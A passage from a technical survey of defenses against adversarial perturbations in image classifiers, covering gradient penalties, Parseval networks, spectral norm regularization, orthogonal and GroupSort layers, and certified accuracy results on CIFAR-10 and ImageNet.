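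Besides smooth activation functions, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients, and a very low initial learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Without these settings, training with a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training failed even in smooth networks, because the gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. They also increased the weight of the penalty gradually over the first five epochs. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from the optimizer rather than the ReLU.

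### The gradients of ordinary and robust networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the loss gradients of published ImageNet networks. The table gives the average l1 norm of these gradients over 10,000 images. The last two columns split the images by whether a 10-step PGD attack on the adversarially trained network fails or succeeds.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
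|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

Adversarial training reduced the average gradient by a factor of 50 to 100, although it never penalizes the gradient directly. Within each robust network, the gradients are also 7 to 11 times smaller on images where the attack fails than on images where it succeeds. Part of that difference arises because the second group includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and the loss gradient tends to be large when the correct class has a low probability.

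A network can have a small gradient at an image and still misclassify it under attack. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.25% of the images correctly under the PGD attack, and the gradient norm on those images averaged only 0.03, far below any value in the robust networks. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

In Swin-B, the gradient penalty made the loss both flatter and closer to linear. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the typical squared error on the interpolation test that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use as a training penalty by a factor of about 110, and adversarial training reduced it by a factor of about 190. At the images themselves, the two robust networks had almost the same curvature and the same average gradient length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network.

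The two networks behave differently farther from the image. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image toward its adversarial version, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalized network, and its loss ended up higher. This may explain why the penalty falls behind at larger budgets. It controls the gradient at the image, but the gradient grows toward the edge of the budget. Penalizing the gradient at randomly perturbed images barely helped, raising robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%, perhaps because random perturbations mostly miss the directions in which the loss curves most.

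### Aligning gradients with edges

Gradients in robust networks also tend to be largest along the edges in an image, where brightness or color changes abruptly. Across the pixels of an image, the correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength averaged −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both the Swin-B trained with a gradient penalty and the adversarially trained one.

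Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether this pattern is a by-product of robustness or contributes to it. They trained a network with a penalty that, like GradAlign, depends on the direction of the network's gradients but not their length. For each image, they picked a class at random, favoring classes to which the network assigned high probability, and computed the gradient of that class's logit. The penalty decreases as the cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of edge strength increases.

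The network reached 35.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was over 60% of what adversarial training achieved, although the penalty used neither attacks nor gradient norms. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. However, penalizing the gradient's direction can make a network less steep as a side effect, just as penalizing steepness made the loss straighter.

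Their unsuccessful variants complicate the causal claim. Aligning the gradient of the loss with the edges failed because training never improved the alignment. Aligning only the absolute values of the logit gradient did train, but gave no robustness. That network's gradients were strong along edges, but their signs flipped rapidly between nearby pixels. The successful version discourages such flips because edge strength is never negative. Strong gradients along edges are therefore not enough for robustness, and the smoothness of the gradient from pixel to pixel may matter more.

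### Robust accuracy on ImageNet in 2026

Reznik and colleagues attacked two networks that RobustBench lists under the 2024 study's name, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. Swin-B had 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both within sampling error of the original 77.78% and 51.58%. The larger Swin-L had 79.6% clean accuracy and 55.5% robust accuracy, the latter nearly 7 points below the 62.3% of an adversarially trained Swin-L on the same images. The training recipes may account for some of that gap, since the adversarially trained network was trained for 300 epochs. Reznik and colleagues tested the released networks without retraining them, so their results confirm the robustness of the penalized Swin-B but not the effect of the activation function.

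According to Bunzel, the most robust ImageNet network on RobustBench in July 2026 had a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. It is an adversarially trained Swin-L with MeanSparse, a modification added after training. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 91.0%. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so more robust networks may now exist.

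## Parseval networks: keeping each layer's weights near orthogonal

A gradient penalty measures the network's slope only at the training images, and the slope can be larger on new images or a short distance from the training images. A limit on the weights can bound the slope everywhere, because the network applies the same weights to every input. If no layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, the whole network can't either.

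### Multiplying the layers' limits

Szegedy and colleagues showed how to compute an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W and constants b computes max(0, Wx + b). Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the weighted sums by Wr, whose length is at most the spectral norm of W times the length of r. The ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W. Multiplying these norms over all layers gives the limit for the network.

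For AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, the limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the remaining layers. Their product is about 793,000, so this calculation guarantees only that a perturbation of length 0.001 moves the logits by at most about 793.

The true figure is probably far smaller. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a limit of 2,510 for another trained copy of AlexNet, but the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled inputs was 0.0073. Sampling can miss the worst case, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 300,000 times. Like Gu and Rigazio's layer penalties, the product includes stretching that later layers or inactive ReLUs cancel out.

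Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, separated the sources of this error in a small network with ordinary training. Their product limit was about 40 times the largest gradient they found at any input, and that gradient was only 1.13 times the largest one they found near the data. Nearly all of the error in this network therefore came from multiplying the layers' limits, and little came from covering inputs far from the data.

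Szegedy and colleagues did not test their proposal to penalize these limits, which they made mainly to reduce errors on new images.

### Penalizing the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, tested a penalty of this kind. Their objective is

loss + (λ/2) · Σ σ(W)², summed over the layers

where σ(W) is the spectral norm. They estimate it with the power method, which multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose Wᵀ, over and over, until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Because the weights change little from one training step to the next, a single multiplication per step is enough if it starts from the previous vector.

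Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks a layer in every direction. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, weight decay reduces all three by the same percentage, while the spectral penalty reduces only the 3. Yoshida and Miyato expected the spectral penalty to preserve more information about the input. They left Gu and Rigazio's layer penalty out of their experiments because it is the same as weight decay if one ignores the activation functions.

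They measured only clean accuracy. With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty did best on all four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 64, it did best on two, and weight decay was slightly better on the other two, which used CIFAR-100.

Later tests of the penalty's robustness gave conflicting results. Roth and colleagues, who had linked adversarial training to operator norms, tried the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. The penalty barely changed the singular values of the network's Jacobian and gave little protection against a 10-step attack. Penalizing the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images matched adversarial training in both robustness and clean accuracy.

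Like Hein and Andriushchenko, Roth and colleagues argue that the steep zones between classes determine a global limit, so penalizing that limit mostly affects those zones. Their networks also used batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer to a standard spread, so it can undo a reduction in the weights before it. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that Yoshida and Miyato ignored this effect in their analysis.

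*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) reports that the same penalty worked better for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noticeably raising both clean accuracy and the average l2 distance to an adversarial example. Most of the gain came from images that had been very close to a decision boundary.

### From the Lipschitz constant to the loss under attack

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every singular value of every hidden layer's weight matrix close to 1, rather than penalizing only the largest. The name comes from Parseval tight frames, which extend the idea of an orthogonal matrix to non-square matrices.

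They start from a bound on the average loss when an attacker has a budget of ε:

loss under attack ≤ clean loss + λ · Λ · ε

Here Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the logits, and λ is that of the loss as a function of the logits. For cross-entropy and Euclidean length, λ is at most √2, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, and this vector has length at most √2.

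If Λ is 1, an l2 perturbation of length 0.25 can therefore raise the loss by at most 0.35. If Λ is 793,000, the limit for AlexNet, the bound is about 280,000, which is too large to be useful. Cisse and colleagues wanted to keep Λ small by giving each hidden layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and derived what that requires for three kinds of layer.

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix for l2 perturbations and the largest sum of absolute weights in any row for l-infinity perturbations.

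In a convolutional layer, the filter moves across the image, so one input value enters several weighted sums. A one-dimensional filter with weights (1, 1, 1)/√3, written as a matrix with one row, has a spectral norm of 1, but if the input has the same value everywhere, the output is 3/√3 ≈ 1.73 times that value. Cisse and colleagues therefore divide the output by the square root of the filter's width, here √3. For a 3-by-3 image filter, the same reasoning gives a divisor of 3.

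This division is safe but can shrink a filter's output more than necessary. The filter (0, 1, 0) leaves its input unchanged, so it needs no correction, yet the division shrinks its output by the same factor of 1.73. Yoshida and Miyato arranged the filter weights in a matrix in the same way but made no correction. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that the spectral norm of this matrix can be a highly inaccurate estimate of the spectral norm of the convolution. Szegedy and colleagues had already given an exact method, which uses a Fourier transform to find the frequency that the filters amplify most.

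A residual block adds its input x to the output of a few layers, f(x). Even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum x + f(x) can have a constant of 2, and a chain of 12 such blocks can reach 2¹² = 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)f(x), whose constant is at most 1. The two coefficients are learned, and after each training step they are moved to the nearest nonnegative pair that adds up to 1. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

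### The update after each training step

For the weights themselves, Cisse and colleagues start from a penalty on departures from orthogonality. Apart from a constant that does not affect training, it is

(β/2) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖²_F

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which makes every singular value 1. Minimizing it completely after every training step would take too long and could undo what the step had learned. The method therefore takes an ordinary training step on the loss, followed by one small step on the penalty:

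W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This second step leaves the directions that W stretches unchanged and turns each singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. The table shows the result for a large β, which makes the effect easy to see, and for the value that Cisse and colleagues used on CIFAR:

| Singular value before | After one step, β = 0.1 | After one step, β = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9982 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
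| 0.5 | 0.5375 | 0.5001 |

Singular values above 1 fall, and those between 0 and 1 rise. With β at 0.0003, each step changes them only slightly. If nothing else changed the weights, a singular value of 2 would reach 1.1 after about 2,400 steps, or six passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. A value of 0.1 would need about 10,000 steps to reach 0.9. Training lasted 200 passes, which was enough time, but every ordinary training step can push the values away from 1. In the fully connected networks, Cisse and colleagues found the final values tightly concentrated around 1.

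The update takes negligible time for convolutional layers because their filters are small. For wide, fully connected layers, the method saves time by updating a random 30% of the rows at each step.

Making a layer's Lipschitz constant small requires reducing only its large singular values. Parseval training also raises the small ones, which keeps the layer from discarding information. In the fourth hidden layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with weight decay, 0.5% of the dimensions captured 99% of the variation in the layer's output. With Parseval training, it took 56% of the dimensions. With adversarial training, it took only 0.4%, which suggests that Parseval and adversarial training work differently.

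### Results on three datasets

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks and attacked them with FGSM. They give the size of the attack as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

The perturbation's Euclidean length is 2.2% of the image's at a ratio of 33, 1% at 40, and 0.3% at 50. The adversarial training in this comparison replaced half of each batch with FGSM examples.

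| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 50 dB | FGSM, 40 dB | FGSM, 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
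| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38% | 97.04% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

Parseval training improved accuracy under attack in every comparison with ordinary training. On both CIFAR datasets it also improved clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defense. Parseval training was more accurate than adversarial training against the smallest perturbations, but on CIFAR-10 it was 5 percentage points behind at 40 dB and almost 16 behind at 33 dB.

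Some results were worse than Cisse and colleagues' summary implies. They write that Parseval networks had higher clean accuracy on all datasets, but their table shows that it was a quarter of a percentage point lower on SVHN. They recommend combining the method with adversarial training for large perturbations, but on CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, the combination was 12 percentage points less accurate than adversarial training alone.

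The weighted averages in the residual blocks seem to matter most under the larger attacks. Without them, the near-orthogonal networks were less accurate than ordinary ones at 33 dB, scoring 61.38% on CIFAR-10 and 32.99% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, however, the networks without the averages did slightly better than the full method at both 40 and 33 dB.

### A single-step attack in a different norm

Cisse and colleagues attacked these networks only with FGSM, so a multi-step attack might lower all of the accuracies. The 84.87% for adversarial training may also be inflated, because training on FGSM examples could have caused catastrophic overfitting.

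The perturbations were also small by later standards. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, ε, so the perturbation's size relative to the image is ε divided by the root-mean-square of the image's values. If that root-mean-square is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then 40 dB corresponds to an ε of 1.3/255, and 33 dB to 2.9/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would be about 24 dB.

The constraint and the attack used different norms as well. Parseval training limits the response to l2 perturbations, while FGSM has an l-infinity budget. If an attacker changes each of n values by at most ε, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to √n · ε. The gap grows with the size of the image:

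| Images | Number of values | l-infinity budget | Largest l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

For CIFAR-10, the length of 1.74 is three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Even for a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to √2 × 1.74 = 2.46, much more than the 0.69 that can be enough to change a label. Protection against every l2 perturbation of length 0.5 guarantees protection against l-infinity perturbations only up to a size of 0.5/55.4, or 2.3/255.

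Cisse and colleagues knew of the mismatch and described a version for l-infinity attacks, but they did not test it. That version would scale each row of a weight matrix so that its absolute weights add up to at most 1.

The method also did not set the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. It left the last layer to weight decay, which discourages large weights but sets no maximum. If every hidden layer had a constant of 1 and the last layer had a spectral norm of 20, the upper bound for the network would be 20. The hidden layers are also only approximately orthogonal, and their errors compound. If 28 layers each had a spectral norm of 1.05, the product would be 3.9. Tsuzuku and colleagues add that the analysis, like Yoshida and Miyato's, left out batch normalization. Cisse and colleagues report neither a Lipschitz constant for a trained network nor certified accuracy. Later researchers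 could compute certified accuracy for networks with exactly orthogonal layers.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that Parseval training improves clean accuracy. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, found this improvement when they trained ten 18-layer residual networks with each method on CIFAR-10. When they added Gaussian noise to the test images, the best results came from combining Parseval training with their own penalty, which limits how much each layer changes the distances between images of different classes. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) estimated the Lipschitz constant of such networks by adding random noise to training images, and found that it was smaller with Parseval training.

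The results against stronger attacks are much less favorable. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) compared Parseval training with its own method, which computes the DeepFool perturbation for each training image and trains the network to make that perturbation larger. It fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks with each defense. Its adversarial training used a fixed set of DeepFool examples, which is a weak form of adversarial training. The PGD attack had a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 (2.6/255) on CIFAR-10.

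| Network | Clean, original | Clean, Parseval | PGD, original | PGD, Parseval | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 33.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.0% | 99.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 50.7% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 79.7% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 27.9% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, network in network | 89.6% | 88.2% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 51.1% |

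Parseval training helped the two CIFAR-10 networks slightly but did not help the two MNIST networks. The average length of a successful DeepFool perturbation also rose on CIFAR-10, by 32% for the small convolutional network and 3% for the other, and hardly changed on MNIST.

Yan and colleagues also ran FGSM at three budgets. At the smallest budget, Parseval training improved three of the four networks. At the largest, which they set so that Deep Defense would fail on half of the images, all four Parseval networks were less accurate than the originals. The drop was mostly slight, but the network-in-network model's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.7%.

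Fine-tuning may have put Parseval training at a disadvantage. On MNIST it lasted about five passes through the data, with β set to 0.0001. At that rate, a singular value near 1 takes almost 3,500 steps to move half the remaining distance to 1. Five passes would be 3,000 steps with batches of 100 images, and Yan and colleagues updated only 30% of each matrix at a time. The MNIST weights may therefore never have come close to orthogonal, and these results are weak evidence about networks that use Parseval training from the start.

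Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with several penalties. One was an orthogonality penalty like that of Cisse and colleagues, without the rest of the Parseval method. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and PGD used nine gradient computations. The last column gives results for PGD with two corrections, which keep the gradient from vanishing when the loss is near zero and smooth the kinks of the ReLU.

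| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 91.7% | 21.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 93.5% | 27.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Spectral norm of each layer set to 1 | 87.3% | 31.5% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 67.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

In Lee and Chandrakasan's experiment, the orthogonality penalty raised accuracy under FGSM by 5 percentage points, about as much as Parseval training did on CIFAR-10 at 40 dB, but under PGD the network classified almost nothing correctly. The original Parseval gains could therefore also have come largely from the choice of attack. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because the network kept the ordinary residual sums and could have had a very large Lipschitz constant even with orthogonal weights. A fair test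 would train a network with the complete method from the start and attack it with PGD at several perturbation sizes.

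## Exact Lipschitz bounds and the guarantees they give

Parseval training pushes each layer's weights toward orthogonality but does not fix the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Later designs limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer by construction, which gives the network a known Lipschitz bound L that holds for all inputs. One forward pass is then enough to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

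### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose the logits have Lipschitz constant L, with all changes measured by Euclidean length. A perturbation δ then moves the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin falls fastest when one of its two logits goes down and the other goes up by the same amount. In that case, the margin falls by √2 times the length of the move. The label therefore cannot change as long as

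‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius, the largest that L and the margin alone can guarantee. For example, a network with one input x and logits Lx/√2 and −Lx/√2 has a margin of √2 · Lx, and its label changes at a distance of exactly x.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks at a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The average slope is therefore 146, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34. Multiplying the scores by a constant can hide a network's gradients, but it does not increase the certified radius, because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

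Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under an attack.

The proof fails if L is only an estimate. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalize violations of a chosen L at randomly sampled points near the training images. Their best MNIST network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, but they call this robustness empirical, since a steep region may lie between the samples.

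A known L also makes certificates fast to compute. The main alternative, randomized smoothing, classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of a street scene, about 600 times faster than smoothing. Each pixel has its own radius, but the attacker has to divide one budget among all the pixels, so the squared budget must be at least the sum of the squared radii of the pixels whose labels change. If four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can change at most two labels, because 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 is below 0.35² ≈ 0.12, but adding 0.3² exceeds it.

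### Putting the radius into the loss

A network with a small L can still have tiny margins, and then its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training therefore builds the required margin into the loss. For a target radius ε, it lowers the correct logit by √2 · Lε relative to the others before computing the cross-entropy.

With two classes, a margin of 1 and a target radius of 0.5, the required margin is 0.71 if L is 1. Subtracting it from the actual margin leaves 0.29, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.56. If L is 2, the required margin is 1.41 and the loss is 0.92. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising the margin or reducing L. Tsuzuku and colleagues had to bound L by multiplying the layers' limits, which gives a very loose bound in ordinary networks. Later methods avoid most of this error by fixing L in advance.

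A related method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose logit is the second-highest original logit plus √2 · Lε. If the extra class has the highest logit, the network has no certificate at radius ε for that image, so training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes optimizes for certified accuracy.

### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of every vector, so they keep the network's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. One way to guarantee orthogonality is to train an unconstrained matrix V and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix.

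Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

P projects any vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P, and P is also symmetric. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I

W is a reflection that reverses the directions in the span of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). These rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is orthogonal. If a training step moves V to (1, 3), the rows become (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), and W is still exactly orthogonal.

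V must have fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square V always gives W = −I. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees takes two reflections in a row.

Convolutions take more work, because making each filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication across channels at each frequency. They then apply the formula to each matrix and transform the result back.

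Earlier formulas for orthogonal layers relied on approximations. SOC approximates a matrix exponential by cutting off its infinite series, which can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. LOT finds a matrix square root by Newton's method, and Lai and colleagues found that it could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The BRONet network combines the new layer with a "logit annealing" loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset like the one in Lipschitz-margin training. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its normal loss, so images that already have large margins influence training less.

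The choice of loss seems to affect certified accuracy more than the choice of layer. On ImageNet, changing the loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the downsampling layer added 0.5 percentage points, and the orthogonal layer added another 0.5. On CIFAR-10, seven ways of constraining the layers gave certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% when the rest of the design was nearly the same.

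### Updates that stay orthogonal

Another approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the training step so that they remain orthogonal. An ordinary step adds a matrix to the weights, which can break their orthogonality. For example, in two dimensions, adding the matrix with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0) to the identity gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005. Multiplying 100 such factors gives a stretch of 64%.

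Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, remove the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiply instead of adding:

W ← W · exp(A), where A = −Aᵀ

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and so is the product. In the example, exp(A) is a rotation by 0.1 radians, which preserves lengths.

The exact exponential takes too long to compute for large matrices, but training large networks needs only small steps. For the smallest steps, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. To stop the errors from accumulating, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data.

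LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so that it only shifts the image. This is true for filters that are small compared with the image, which is the case that matters in practice. Their proof has a gap for larger filters, because (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length on a ring of three pixels. Based on this argument, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

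### The absolute value problem

Even with orthogonal weights, the activation function can keep a network from reaching the slope that its Lipschitz bound allows. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its first layer has weights 1 and −1, and its second has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces both norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|.

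Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a network limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix to 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear and so cannot represent |x|. The theorem applies to any activation function that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, such as the ReLU or sigmoid. In a ReLU network, for example, an orthogonal matrix preserves the gradient's length on the backward pass, but the ReLU deletes the entries that belong to inactive units. To keep the length at 1, every unit that affects the output must stay active, which makes the network linear.

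Their remedy is GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, the layer can compute |x| as follows:

1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2.
2. Sorting puts the larger value first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

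Both weight matrices now have a spectral norm of 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also reproduce the ReLU, because sorting x and 0 puts max(0, x) first.

Anil and colleagues tested Lipschitz-constrained networks on a task where a perfect score of 1 requires a slope of 1 almost everywhere. With 128 inputs and three layers, the ReLU network scored 0.51. GroupSort networks, which sort the units of each layer within groups, scored 0.87 with groups of two and 1.00 with the whole layer as one group. With 512 inputs, the three scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. The researchers also trained MNIST classifiers with the Lipschitz constant capped at 10. The ReLU network's steepest measured slope was only about 8, while the GroupSort network's was much closer to 10.

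"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proves that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row of the weight matrices. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when the spectral norm is limited instead, as is usual for l2 certificates.

Changing the activation function is not the only solution. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, keep the ReLU but use residual layers of the form

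x − τ · Wᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2

Such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes x − 2 · max(0, x) = −|x|, and the next layer can flip the sign to give |x|. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply, because subtracting the ReLU's output from x means the layer's output can fall as x rises. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer sorts them, as GroupSort does.

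Murari and colleagues proved that these networks, given enough width and depth, can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof limits the constant of the whole network but not the norm of the first linear layer. Earlier networks of this type do limit that norm, so the theorem does not cover them. A second version of the theorem has explicit limits throughout and a fixed width, but it also applies only to a single output. A classifier has one output per class, and for several outputs Murari and colleagues could not ensure that the approximating network itself keeps a constant of 1.

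### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These are the CIFAR-10 results for BRONet and LipNeXt. All certificates are for l2 perturbations.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
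| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
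| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison have clean accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Classifiers with an exact bound are about 7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 34 points less accurate on ImageNet, though differences in architecture and training data account for part of both gaps.

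The best adversarially trained networks have robust accuracies against l-infinity attacks of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. These figures are not comparable with the certified accuracies, which are for l2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate of 36/255 covers l-infinity perturbations only up to 0.65/255, so LipNeXt's 81.7% is a guarantee against much smaller changes than the 75.28% was measured against.

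In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) compare variants of ResNet-18 in a single norm. They trained the variants on CIFAR-10 and attacked all of them with AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. The last column follows from the radius formula.

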